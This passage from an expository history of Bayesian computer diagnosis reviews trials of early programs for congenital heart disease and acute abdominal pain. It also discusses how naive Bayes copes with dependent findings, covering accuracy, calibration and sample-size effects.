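A proper comparison of the program with physicians followed in 1963, when Toronto, Veasy and Warner reported on 74 patients in *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*. Three physicians made 202 examinations in total, and after each one the physician listed the possible diagnoses with a probability for each. The program then made its own list from that physician's findings. Catheterisation, surgery or autopsy established the correct diagnosis.

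| Examiner | Examinations | Correct disease given at least 1%: physician | Correct disease given at least 1%: program | Average probability of correct disease: physician | Average probability of correct disease: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatric cardiologist | 56 | 95% | 89% | 76% | 73% |
| Clinical physiologist | 72 | 96% | 93% | 63% | 67% |
| Resident in internal medicine | 74 | 76% | 88% | 48% | 50% |
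| All | 202 | 88% | 90% | 61% | 62% |

The program was about as good as the physicians overall. Working from the resident's notes, it included the correct disease more often than the resident did. Its results depended heavily on who had examined the patient. It assigned the correct disease an average probability of 73 per cent when it used the cardiologist's findings and 50 per cent when it used the resident's.

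The 1 per cent threshold is lenient, so the average probabilities are the more informative half of the table. But the physicians were not an entirely independent standard. The initials of the cardiologist and the physiologist are those of Veasy and Toronto, who had helped to write the program. Where their case records were inadequate, the program used the group's own estimates, and Toronto and colleagues described it as partly a model of their own reasoning. That may be one reason its probabilities followed the cardiologist's fairly closely (a correlation of 0.73) but the resident's hardly at all (0.19).

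The test also showed that the priors could be badly wrong without ruining the results. The table gave a normal heart a prior probability of 10 per cent, but nearly 32 per cent of the 128 examinations by the two more experienced physicians were of normal hearts. The program's posteriors for a normal heart averaged 24 per cent, so the findings had made up about two-thirds of the difference.

Toronto and colleagues then revised the table using about 637 cases, added X-ray findings and dropped most of the vague symptoms. A year later, Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964) reported in *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease* that the program was as accurate as an experienced specialist and still improving. The physicians had improved too, and the group suggested that preparing data for the computer and seeing its diagnoses might have helped.

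### Choosing the next test

Warner's program required a complete checklist, but a physician usually starts with a few observations and uses them to decide what to do next, because tests take time and money and some carry risks. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) described a program that worked this way. At each step, it compared the risk of diagnosing immediately with the cost of another test and the value of what the test might reveal.

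Suppose, in the invented example, that a wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 100 units, that each of the two findings requires its own test, and that each test adds a loss of 1. With no tests, the best choice is B, which has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is 40. The first test is positive 41 per cent of the time, in which case the best choice is A; otherwise it is B. Averaged over both results, the chance of a correct diagnosis rises from 60 to 72 per cent, so the expected loss falls to 28, or 29 including the test. The second test alone would reduce it only to 37, or 38 including the test. The program therefore picks the first test.

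If the first test is negative, the program stops, because B remains the best choice whatever the second test shows. If the first test is positive, the second could change the diagnosis from A back to B. The second test then lowers the expected loss by about 3 units at a cost of 1, so the program runs it.

Gorry tried this method on congenital heart disease in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1967). Warner supplied the probabilities, which by then covered 35 diseases, and nine case histories with confirmed diagnoses. Given all the findings, Gorry's program produced the same posteriors as Warner's. In sequential mode, it started with the results of seven tests and chose an average of 5.8 more, whereas a complete work-up took 33. One patient needed no further tests, and three needed ten each.

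The shorter series of tests lost little accuracy, since it gave the same leading diagnosis as the full findings in all nine cases, but that diagnosis was correct in only three. In one case, even with the full findings, the program gave the wrong disease a probability that rounded to 100 per cent. Nine cases are too few to estimate accuracy, and these were hardly typical, since two of the patients had diseases listed in Warner's original table as one referral in a thousand.

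Rare diseases were a weakness in the 1968 results too. The program now covered 35 diseases and 57 signs and symptoms. Borst (1999), in a commentary also titled *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, reanalysed Gorry and Barnett's published figures. The program gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.69 for diseases with more than ten cases and 0.26 for the rest. Borst suggested that the program may have had better probabilities for the common diseases, though chance could also explain the gap. A low prior would have a similar effect even if every probability were right, because a rare disease needs stronger evidence to overtake a common one.

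The method also needed a cost for every test and every mistake, on a single scale. For example, mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one might have a cost of 1,000,000, and the reverse a cost of 100,000. Gorry and Barnett admitted that such costs were "undoubtedly extremely difficult" to determine in practice. The costs could also dominate the result. In one of Gorry's experiments with bone tumours, missing one type of tumour had such a high cost that the program diagnosed it in all seven simulated patients, although only two had it.

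That experiment also exposed a shortcut in Gorry's program, which looked only one test ahead. It could therefore stop when no single test seemed worthwhile, even if two tests together would have settled the diagnosis. Looking further ahead took too much computation. With 35 diseases and 20 available tests, each with two results, looking one test ahead requires 1,400 updated probabilities, and looking a second test ahead requires another 53,200. Computing time was a real obstacle to planning the tests, though not to calculating a posterior.

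Warner's group later built its own sequential program for taking patients' histories, described in *A Sequential Bayesean Approach to History Taking and Diagnosis* (Warner, Rutherford and Houtchens, 1972). The program covered 134 diseases and 320 questions. It looked for questions whose answers differed most between the two leading diseases, which avoided the expected-loss calculation. If a patient reported chest pain, the program asked follow-up questions about the pain and then left the original answer out of the calculation, because it was not independent of the follow-up answers.

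The table held 42,880 probabilities, each in a single byte, and the computer needed only one row or column in memory at a time. Patients took less than ten minutes to answer the questions, and the computing cost less than a dollar per patient. The probabilities were the authors' own estimates. To improve them, the authors recruited ten specialists and began recording the answers and final diagnoses of about 30 new patients a day.

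## What clinical trials of naive Bayes found

Warner's history-taking program used its authors' own estimates, whereas a group in Leeds led by the surgeon F. T. de Dombal counted real cases. The Leeds program used naive Bayes to diagnose acute abdominal pain, meaning pain that began within the past week. Over the next two decades, hospitals in several countries tried the program or close variants of it. Reported accuracy ranged from about 50 per cent to 92 per cent. Because the formula stayed the same, most of the difference must have come from the patients, the doctors and the numbers in the table.

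### The Leeds program

Abdominal pain suited naive Bayes. Surgeons see it often, diagnose it mainly from symptoms and a physical examination, and can usually check the diagnosis by operating. A short list of diseases covers almost every patient on a surgical ward. The Leeds program chose among seven diagnoses: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, an obstructed small bowel, pancreatitis, a perforated peptic ulcer, diverticular disease (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) and "non-specific abdominal pain". Doctors used the last label when they found no cause, as with about half the patients.

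The doctor filled in a form with 36 items, such as the patient's age, where the pain began and whether the abdomen was rigid, according to *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006), a review for Britain's National Health Service. The group had first checked how consistently clinicians recorded each item. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (Hasman, 1999) reports that the group dropped the items that doctors interpreted very differently and defined the rest precisely.

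The probabilities came from the records of 600 earlier patients. With the independence assumption, a model with seven diseases and 36 yes-or-no items needs 252 conditional probabilities. The actual number was somewhat higher because some items, such as the site of the pain, have more than two possible answers.

The group tested the program in 1971 on 304 emergency patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds. They entered the findings that the registrar (a surgeon in specialist training) had recorded on first seeing the patient, and kept the program's answer from the doctors. The program's leading diagnosis matched the final one in 91.8 per cent of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6 per cent, the registrars in 77.0 per cent and the newly qualified house surgeons in 72.2 per cent. The senior doctors had an advantage because they often saw the patient hours later,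 when the signs had become clearer.

Only 15 of the program's 25 errors were wrong choices among the seven diseases. In eight others, the patient had a disease that was not on the list, and in the remaining two, the doctors could not agree on which findings to enter.

The most important decision was whether a patient had appendicitis or non-specific pain, because only appendicitis needs an operation. The program recognised 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed it in six patients with non-specific pain. The senior doctors recognised 75 and wrongly diagnosed it in 27, so they both missed more cases and raised more false alarms. Surgeons may have good reason to diagnose appendicitis too often, since missing a case is more dangerous than removing a healthy appendix, but that caution should have led them to miss fewer cases than the program.

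### Counted cases and doctors' estimates

Some researchers hoped to avoid the slow work of counting cases. In *Subjective probabilities in medical diagnosis* (1969), Gustafson, Ward Edwards and colleagues blamed the limited impact of diagnostic programs on the shortage of easily retrievable data, and proposed using physicians' estimates instead. Edwards was also the researcher whose doubts about hospital records Shortliffe and Buchanan later quoted.

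The Leeds group tested this idea in 1972. In a trial with 472 patients, D. J. Leaper and colleagues ran the same program on two sets of probabilities, one counted from the 600 cases and the other estimated by clinicians. Hasman reports that the program did significantly worse with the estimates, and that the group concluded that large surveys of real patients were still necessary.

Liu and colleagues report that in its better run, the program recognised 120 of 121 patients with appendicitis and correctly ruled it out in 96 per cent of the others. In the other run, presumably the one with the estimates, it recognised 111 and correctly ruled out the disease in 95 per cent of the others. Unaided doctors recognised 106 of 122 and correctly ruled it out in 87 per cent. The program therefore recognised nine fewer cases with the estimates, but it still did better than the doctors.

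Appendicitis is a favourable example because these doctors saw it more than any other surgical disease. They had far less experience to draw on when estimating how often pancreatitis causes a particular symptom, since only eight of the 304 patients in the first trial had pancreatitis. The counted probabilities also came from the hospital where the group tested the program, so they suited its patients unusually well. The trial therefore supports a limited version of the data objection. Clinicians could supply usable probabilities for a common disease, but counting gave better ones. A program that covers many rare diseases would depend most on clinicians' estimates for those diseases, where the estimates are likely to be weakest.

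### Doctors who improved during the trial

De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks (1974) reported that the program was correct in 91.5 per cent of 552 cases at Leeds, and the senior clinicians in 81.2 per cent. The 552 patients probably include the 304 from the first trial, so the result is probably not an independent confirmation. The first trial took in about 28 patients a month. At that rate, reaching 552 would take 20 months, which is the time from the start of the first trial to the end of the later one in August 1972.

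The new finding was that the doctors' own diagnoses improved markedly during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before the surgeon operated fell from 36 per cent to 4 per cent. The share of operations in which surgeons found nothing that needed surgery also dropped sharply. After the trial ended, both figures moved back towards their earlier levels. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of describing each case to a computer.

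A hospital in West Lothian, Scotland, provided a rough test of this explanation. The first doctor's diagnostic accuracy there rose from 55 to 77 per cent after the Leeds system was introduced, although the program's answers came back too late to influence many decisions. The structured form and the knowledge that someone would check the diagnosis probably accounted for most of the gain.

In the 1980s, eight English hospitals tried the program on desktop computers, using probabilities drawn from 6,000 patients in 13 countries. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared 4,075 patients seen before the program was introduced with 12,662 seen afterwards. This Adams was a Leeds emergency physician, not the critic who wrote about MYCIN. The first doctor's diagnosis was correct in 45.6 per cent of cases before and 65.3 per cent after. The proportion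 of inflamed appendices that had burst fell from 23.7 to 11.5 per cent, and operations that found nothing needing surgery fell from 313 a year to 174.

Four of the hospitals tried to separate the causes by giving different groups of doctors different kinds of help. Forms alone raised accuracy from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent. Among doctors who had forms and were encouraged to use the computer, accuracy was 64.8 per cent. When doctors also received feedback on their own performance, every hospital averaged at least 68 per cent. More than half the gain from forms and computer together came with the forms, which required no probability theory.

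Part of the overall improvement also came from more complete records. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and far fewer doctors left the diagnosis blank after the system was introduced. But firm wrong diagnoses also fell from 44.0 to 31.3 per cent of cases, so more complete records do not explain the whole improvement.

Liu and colleagues searched for randomised trials of how decision aids affected patients and found only one, with 5,193 patients. Doctors without any decision aid admitted 42.8 per cent of their patients to hospital, while doctors in the three groups with some form of aid admitted between 34.2 and 38.5 per cent. The groups showed no clear difference in burst appendices or unnecessary operations.

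The main comparison in that trial may not have been randomised, though. Whipps Cross Hospital in London, one of the eight hospitals in the 1986 study, contributed 5,194 patients and admitted 42.8 per cent of them in the period before the computer arrived. If these are the same patients as in the trial, the doctors "without any aid" were the doctors of the earlier period, and only the choice between forms, computer and feedback would have been randomised.

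Liu and colleagues also estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer program. Their estimate depends on several assumptions, but even a much smaller advantage would be a strong reason to choose the checklist.

### Why the program did worse elsewhere

The program's own accuracy in the eight-hospital study was 68.2 per cent, far below the 91.8 per cent at Leeds. Liu and colleagues' review shows a similar decline in the diagnosis of appendicitis. The table gives six tests of the Leeds system:

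| Year of report | Place | Testers | Appendicitis recognised | Other patients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Original centre | Developers | 84 of 85 (99%) | 208 of 217 (96%) |
| 1976 | Another centre | Developers | 31 of 34 (91%) | 69 of 70 (99%) |
| 1980 | Another centre | Developers | 83 of 102 (81%) | 164 of 211 (78%) |
| 1987 | Another centre | Others | 13 of 18 (72%) | 31 of 59 (53%) |
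| 1992 | Another centre | Others | 82 of 130 (63%) | 1,757 of 1,855 (95%) |
| 1993 | Another centre | Others | 111 of 211 (53%) | 938 of 1,043 (90%) |

The most negative assessment came from a Scottish study, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989), which tested two programs on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. The first program was correct in 48 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version in 56 to 62 per cent. Clinicians were correct in 65 per cent of cases at all three hospitals. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

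That conclusion was too broad. Sutton's figures compare a program with a doctor, whereas most of the reported benefits came from doctors who used a program along with forms and feedback. The first program also had no categories for gynaecological and urinary causes of pain, which are common in a general emergency department. For appendicitis alone, Liu and colleagues' figures show that a Bayesian program by Sutton recognised about as many cases as the doctors did (81.2 per cent to their 80.8 per cent), though it raised more false alarms. Sutton's results do show that the method does not always achieve the accuracy reported from Leeds.

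Missing categories were also a problem at Leeds when the program was used outside the surgical ward. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) tried it in the same hospital's emergency department. They began with 1,537 patients and excluded 341, most of whom had had pain for more than a week or had some other identifiable condition. Among the remaining 1,196, the program was right in about 65 per cent of cases and the doctors in about 66 per cent.

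By the time patients reach a surgical ward, someone has already judged that they may need an operation. In figures that Liu and colleagues quote, only 4 per cent of patients admitted directly to a British surgical ward had a condition outside the seven Leeds categories, compared with 12 per cent of those who came through an emergency department. This difference could explain about 8 of the 27 percentage points by which the program's accuracy was lower in the emergency department than on the ward. In rural Norway, 18 per cent of patients fell outside the categories, and the program was right in 53 per cent of all cases. It must therefore have been wrong about roughly a third of the patients whose conditions it did cover.

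The quality of the findings probably accounts for part of the rest. Patients in an emergency department are often at an earlier stage of their illness, before the typical signs appear, and a junior doctor usually examines them. Adams and colleagues said this was why their results fell short of the original ones, which had relied on registrars. The Salt Lake City heart program had also performed worse when it used the resident's notes instead of the cardiologist's.

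Moving the table of probabilities to a new hospital caused further problems. Hasman points out that hospitals receive different mixtures of patients, which changes the priors, and that their doctors may use the same term for different signs, which changes the conditional probabilities. Appendicitis accounted for 28 per cent of patients in the first Leeds trial but only 6 per cent in the 1992 trial, so a program that kept the Leeds prior would send many patients with healthy appendices to surgery.

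But outdated priors can't be the whole explanation. Too high a prior for appendicitis would cause false alarms, but in the 1992 trial the program raised few and missed more than a third of the real cases. The findings recorded for the missed cases must have been less typical of appendicitis as the table described it. Hasman adds that differences in terminology could make the program dangerous, and that clinicians at a new site needed training to use it properly.

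Liu and colleagues compared 30 tests of many different diagnostic aids and found that accuracy also varied with where the aid was tested and who tested it. They measured accuracy as the odds that the aid indicates appendicitis in a patient who has it, divided by the same odds in a patient without it. For the first Leeds trial, these odds are 84 to 1 and 9 to 208, so the ratio is about 1,900. Across the 30 tests, the ratio was about eight times as high when an aid was tested at the centre that had developed it as when it was tested elsewhere, and about three times as high when the developers did the testing as when others did.

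### Programs that allowed for related findings

None of these explanations involves the independence assumption, which critics of naive Bayes considered its obvious flaw. Abdominal symptoms are related (a rigid abdomen is usually tender too), so several researchers tried to find out how much the assumption reduced accuracy.

Séroussi (1986), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain when Taking into Account Interactions*, used data on 6,916 patients from a French research group. One version of the program assumed independence, and the other used the Lancaster model, which corrects for relations between pairs of findings. In the Lancaster model, the probability of a set of findings in one disease is

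product of the single probabilities × (1 + the sum of (r − 1) over all pairs)

Here r is the frequency with which two findings occur together in that disease, divided by the frequency expected if they were independent. If two findings each occur in half the patients with a disease, independence predicts that 25 per cent will have both. If 40 per cent have both, r is 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6. With no other findings, the formula gives 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.40, which is correct.

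With 36 yes-or-no findings there are 630 pairs, so a model that allows for dependence between pairs needs 666 numbers for each disease. Assuming independence takes 36, and the full table would take about 69 billion. The pairwise model leaves out any relation that involves three or more findings. On a test set of 1,000 patients, Séroussi found that allowing for pairs was significantly more accurate than assuming independence and brought the program up to the clinicians' level.

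Gammerman and Thatcher (1991), in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, used hospital records covering nine diagnostic groups. For each group, they used a series of statistical tests to pick out the symptoms whose presence or absence was most relevant to the diagnosis. If a disease depends on six such symptoms, there are only 64 combinations, and a few thousand past cases may be enough to estimate the probabilities without assuming independence. However, the program ignores any information the remaining symptoms would have added.

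*The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs* (Todd and Stamper, 1994) compared methods on a third set of patients, 1,270 women whose abdominal pain might have had a gynaecological cause. Some of the programs were statistical, and others used rules or other expert knowledge. Neither kind became significantly more accurate when it took interactions into account, and naive Bayes came close to the best accuracy the data allowed.

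This result doesn't necessarily contradict Séroussi's. The French data covered more than five times as many patients, and estimating hundreds of pairs reliably requires many cases. With fewer cases, errors in the extra estimates can cancel out the benefit of a more realistic model. The two groups of patients also had different diseases, whose symptoms may be related to different degrees.

Todd and Stamper found one method at least as accurate as naive Bayes. It looked for the most similar past patients and used their diagnoses. They preferred it for clinical use because it was more accountable. A doctor can look up the earlier cases and judge whether they resemble the present one, but a product of probabilities is harder to check.

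More elaborate methods did not clearly outperform doctors either. In the trials that Liu and colleagues reviewed, a program based on logistic regression, which can allow for correlated findings, recognised 88 per cent of appendicitis cases, while doctors recognised 93 per cent and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Four neural networks, all tested on the same patients, recognised between 55 and 87 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the doctors. Across all 30 tests, Liu and colleagues found no evidence that accuracy depended on the method of reasoning, but their estimate was imprecise, so they could have missed a fairly large difference between naive Bayes and logistic regression.

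Hasman similarly reports that in the early research the choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. Wilson and colleagues' trial is perhaps the clearest evidence for this. At the Leeds hospital, the program was right in 92 per cent of cases on the surgical ward and 65 per cent in the emergency department, although it made the same independence assumption in both. Dependence between findings may reduce accuracy more in some groups of patients than in others, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Dependence did reduce accuracy somewhat in the French data, but correcting for it only brought the program up to the doctors' level.

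### Later assessments

De Dombal (1990), in *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain*, drew on studies of nearly 100,000 patients to argue that such programs were feasible. Liu and colleagues (2006) reached a more limited conclusion, that the diagnostic aids were potentially useful for confirming appendicitis but unsuitable for ruling it out. The aids produced about 38 per cent fewer false alarms than unaided doctors, but may also have missed more cases. Liu and colleagues also thought well-designed checklists, on paper or on a computer, were promising.

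More recent research uses other methods, but its results look much like the early ones from Leeds. *WSES project on decision support systems based on artificial neural networks*, a 2021 review of emergency surgery, describes a study of 801 patients in which three neural networks diagnosed appendicitis with an accuracy of 97.8 to 99.8 per cent, compared with 72.2 per cent for a simple clinical score. The Leeds program had recognised 99 per cent of appendicitis cases on its home ward in 1971, and 53 per cent in another centre's test two decades later.

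## What happens when findings are not independent

Allowing for related findings improved accuracy in one set of patients with abdominal pain and made no significant difference in another. Assuming independence can cause large errors in a posterior, but correcting them may not improve accuracy, largely because a program can be badly wrong about a disease's probability and still rank the right disease first.

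### Counting a finding twice

Suppose a disease has a prior of 0.1 and a finding has a likelihood ratio of 9. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so the finding raises the posterior to 0.5. If the patient's record lists the same finding under two names, a program that treats them as separate findings multiplies the odds by 9 again and reports a posterior of 0.9. A third name would bring it to 0.99.

Real findings are seldom exact copies, but partial overlap also leads naive Bayes to overcount evidence. If the odds are even after the first finding, and a second finding has a likelihood ratio of 9 by itself but only 3 once the first is known, the posterior should be 0.75. Naive Bayes gives 0.9 because it uses the ratio of 9.

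Repeated evidence against a disease pushes its probability too low in the same way. *A Causal Bayesian Model for the Diagnosis of Appendicitis* (Schwartz, Baron and Clarke, 1986) cites 1983 simulations by Russek, Kronmal and Fisher in which assuming independence made probabilities above 0.5 too high and those below 0.5 too low, but did not change the order of the diseases. Both results are tendencies, and both have simple counterexamples.

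### Wrong probabilities and wrong rankings

The table below shows the effect of counting the finding twice for other prior probabilities of the disease. The only alternative hypothesis is that the patient does not have the disease.

| Prior | Correct posterior | Posterior if counted twice | More probable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | No disease, either way |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.81 | Changes from no disease to disease |
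| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.95 | Disease, either way |

All three posteriors are wrong, but the ranking changes only in the middle row. For this finding, double counting puts the wrong alternative first only if the prior is between about 1.2 and 10 per cent. Below that range, the alternative does not rank first even when the evidence is counted twice, and above it, counting the evidence once is enough to rank it first.

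Many dependent findings can also leave the ranking of diseases unchanged. Suppose that several diseases have equal priors and that every finding appears twice in the record. The program then squares each disease's product of likelihoods, which preserves their order. However, if the leading disease should be four times as probable as its only rival, the program makes it sixteen times as probable, so its probability rises from 80 to 94 per cent.

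The ranking of diseases is more likely to be wrong when some findings are repeated more than others, because three versions of one weak finding can outweigh a single strong one. It can also be wrong when two findings are related in one disease but not in another.

In an invented example, 60 per cent of patients with disease A have two particular murmurs and the rest have neither. In disease B, each murmur occurs in 70 per cent of patients, independently of the other, so 49 per cent have both. If the two diseases are equally common and a patient has both murmurs, the probability of A is 55 per cent. Naive Bayes multiplies 0.6 by 0.6 for disease A, gets 36 per cent instead of 60, and puts the probability of A at only 42 per cent. Dependence between findings can therefore make the program underconfident, rather than overconfident, in the disease it affects.

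### When naive Bayes still picks the right answer

By the 1990s, machine learning researchers had noticed that naive Bayes often did well on data with obviously related findings. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, explained this by separating two ways of scoring a program. Zero-one loss counts only whether the program chose the right class, such as the right disease. Squared error measures how far its probability was from the true one.

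Suppose a disease has a true probability of 0.51 and the program calculates 0.99. The squared error is large (0.48 squared, or 0.23), but the program has chosen the more probable alternative, and no method could choose better from the same findings. With two classes, naive Bayes makes the best possible choice whenever the class with the larger product also has the higher true probability, however far the estimated probability is from the true one.

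Domingos and Pazzani worked through a case with three findings, A, B and C, in which B is a copy of A. The two classes are equally common, and A and C are independent. Let p be the probability of the disease given A alone, and q its probability given C alone. The correct rule is to choose the disease if

p × q > (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Naive Bayes counts A twice, so it chooses the disease if

p² × q > (1 − p)² × (1 − q)

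If p is 0.3 and q is 0.9, both the correct rule and naive Bayes choose the disease. If q is only 0.8, the correct probability is 63 per cent, but naive Bayes gives 42 per cent and chooses wrongly. The two rules disagree only when A and C point in opposite directions with roughly similar strength. If every combination of p and q were equally common, they would disagree in about 10 per cent of cases. A third copy of A would raise this to 14 per cent. Each further copy would add less than the one before, and the total would never exceed 25 per cent.

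Domingos and Pazzani proved that naive Bayes makes the best choice in half of the space of possible values for the true probability and the two products. This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because tossing a coin between two classes would also give the better choice half the time. The calculation treats the products as unrelated to the true probability, but in practice they are usually closely related.

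The tests on real data are better evidence. Domingos and Pazzani tested naive Bayes on 28 standard data sets, several of them medical, against three more elaborate learning programs: one that built decision trees, one that derived rules, and one that compared each new case with stored ones. Naive Bayes had the highest average accuracy, 79.1 per cent, against 76.2 to 77.6 per cent for the others. It was more accurate than the decision-tree program on 19 of the sets.

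Naive Bayes could perform well even when findings were not independent. In the hepatitis data, 58 per cent of the findings were appreciably related to at least one other finding among patients with the same outcome, yet naive Bayes was the most accurate of the four programs. Across the data sets, the average amount of dependence explained only 4 per cent of the variation in naive Bayes's lead over the decision-tree program. The measure of dependence covered only pairs of findings, so it would have missed relations that appear only among three or more.

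Naive Bayes can choose the correct diagnosis every time even when its independence assumption is false. Suppose a patient has a condition exactly when two findings are both present, and all four combinations of findings are equally common. Among people without the condition, each finding occurs in a third of cases, but the two never occur together, so they are strongly dependent. For a patient with both findings, naive Bayes compares 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 0.25 for the condition with 3/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.08 against it. It correctly chooses the condition, but gives it a probability of 75 per cent instead of 100. For anyone missing a finding, the product for the condition is zero, so naive Bayes correctly rules it out. Domingos and Pazzani proved that the choice is always correct for conditions that require every finding on a list, however long, and for those that require at least one.

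Naive Bayes can fail when a definition requires a minimum number of findings, as some diagnostic criteria do. If a condition requires at least 8 of 25 findings, naive Bayes also diagnoses it in people with 6 or 7, even after learning from every possible combination. Shifting the threshold corrects this error, so it comes more from a badly placed cut-off than from a lack of information.

These results also help explain why correcting for dependence helped so unevenly in the abdominal-pain studies. In one artificial problem with six findings, naive Bayes was right in 92.8 per cent of cases. Domingos and Pazzani then treated one pair of findings as a single combined finding, which removes the independence assumption for that pair. Combining the two most closely related findings lowered accuracy to 90.1 per cent, while combining the two least related raised it to 96.9 per cent. The largest violation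 of independence may therefore not be the one that causes the mistakes, so a designer should test which corrections improve diagnosis.

### Fewer numbers and smaller samples

Naive Bayes has another advantage when the probabilities come from counted cases, because each estimate draws on more patients. Suppose a hospital has records of 50 patients with a disease, and 40 per cent of such patients have a given finding. An estimate of that percentage from the 50 records will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. A program that allows for dependence also needs to know how common a second finding is among patients who have the first. That estimate rests on about 20 patients and will typically be off by 11 points. If each finding occurs in 40 per cent of cases and the findings are roughly independent, only one or two of the 50 patients will have the first four, which is too few to give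 a useful estimate of how common a fifth is among such patients.

When findings are related, naive Bayes has high bias, which is error that remains even with unlimited data, because it wrongly assumes the findings are independent. It has low variance, which is error that comes from having a limited sample, because it estimates few numbers, each from many cases. Domingos and Pazzani argued that bias in the probabilities often leaves the choice of class unchanged, whereas variance is more likely to alter it.

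One test compared naive Bayes with a decision-tree program on artificial problems defined by sets of rules, which suited the decision-tree program much better. With unlimited data, that program would have made no errors, while naive Bayes would still have been wrong about a third of the time. Even so, naive Bayes was more accurate with samples of up to about 1,000 cases, and its advantage extended to larger samples when there were more findings.

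Hand and Yu (2001), in *Idiot's Bayes*, examined the evidence and explanations for the belief that naive Bayes can often beat more sophisticated methods even though its independence assumption is typically false. Zaidi, Cerquides and colleagues (2013) cite this article as part of the evidence that naive Bayes compares well with more complex methods, especially when data are scarce. The advantage can disappear with more data. Kohavi (1996), in *Scaling Up the Accuracy of Naive-Bayes Classifiers*, found that naive Bayes was less accurate than decision trees on some larger databases.

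The critics' complaint about missing data therefore partly supports naive Bayes, at least when the probabilities come from counted cases. It may not when experts supply the probabilities, because an expert who knows that two findings nearly always occur together can say so without examining thousands of records.

### When the probability itself matters

A correct ranking is enough if the program's only job is to name the most likely disease. Henrion and colleagues distinguish this job from choosing further tests and choosing a treatment, which both require weighing drawbacks against benefits. Suppose an operation is worth its risks only if the probability of the disease is above 80 per cent. In the last row of the earlier table, the correct posterior is 69 per cent, but the program reports 95. The disease is the more probable alternative either way, so the program names it correctly, but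 it wrongly recommends the operation. It may also stop asking for tests too early.

For these decisions, the probabilities need to be well calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the patients given a 70 per cent probability of having the disease should have it. Monti and Cooper (1998), in *The impact of modeling the dependencies among patient findings on classification accuracy and calibration*, separately tested how dependence affects calibration and accuracy. They used records of 2,287 patients with pneumonia, each described by 158 items, and predicted which patients would die within 30 days, suffer a severe complication or need intensive care for certain emergencies. They built the models from 1,601 cases and tested them on the other 686.

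One model was naive Bayes. Another extended it with an unobserved variable that, together with the outcome, influenced all the findings, so that findings could be related even among patients with the same outcome. The two ranked patients by risk almost equally well. Naive Bayes assigned a higher risk to a patient who had a bad outcome than to one who did not 85.05 per cent of the time, compared with 84.93 per cent for the extended model.

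Monti and Cooper grouped the test patients by predicted probability, in steps of ten percentage points, and compared the predictions in each group with the actual outcomes. Naive Bayes's predictions were consistent with the true frequency in one of the six groups to which it assigned patients, and the extended model's were consistent in four of nine. Allowing for dependence therefore improved calibration without improving accuracy, although the extended model's predictions were still wrong in more than half of its groups. The comparison was rough because a group with few patients has a wide margin of error, which makes it easy for a prediction to count as consistent.

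A third model linked the findings to one another and to the outcome only through the unobserved variable. It passed the calibration test in three of four groups, but it gave no patient a probability above 40 per cent and was significantly worse at ranking patients. Good calibration is therefore not enough either. A program that gave every patient the average risk would be well calibrated but useless to a doctor.

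Whether the better probabilities justify the extra work depends on how they affect decisions. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* compared two versions of an expert system for lymph-node diseases. One version wrongly assumed that findings were independent, and the other represented the relations among them. The paper concluded that representing these relations was cost-effective in this field, and that the more complex version was at least as accurate as the expert whose knowledge it contained.

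### Charniak's reply to the critics

Most of this evidence came after the main argument over probability in AI. In 1983, Charniak answered the complaint about independence with reasoning alone. Charniak had planned to write a paper explaining the limitations of Bayesian statistics, but they seemed less important on closer examination.

Charniak argues that dependence among symptoms is a problem for any program that weighs evidence, not only for probabilistic ones. Such a program must determine how much a new symptom should count for or against each disease. If that depends on the exact group of symptoms already observed, the program needs a separate number for every group, and nobody can supply them all, whether they are probabilities or other scores. He writes that wild dependence among symptoms "will kill any scheme whatsoever". MYCIN, for example, can also count the same evidence twice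 when it combines certainty factors.

This part of the argument shows that the critics' own programs needed something like independence too. It doesn't show that the assumption is true, so Charniak went on to examine what the Bayesian formula actually assumes. The version in the 1983 paper was

P(d | s1, …, sn) = P(d) × P(s1 | d) × … × P(sn | d) / [P(s1) × … × P(sn)]

The numerator of the naive Bayes formula is correct only if symptoms are independent among patients with the disease. The denominator also requires them to be independent in the population at large, which Charniak called completely unreasonable. Vomiting and diarrhoea, like any two symptoms that tend to have the same cause, occur together far more often than they would if they were independent.

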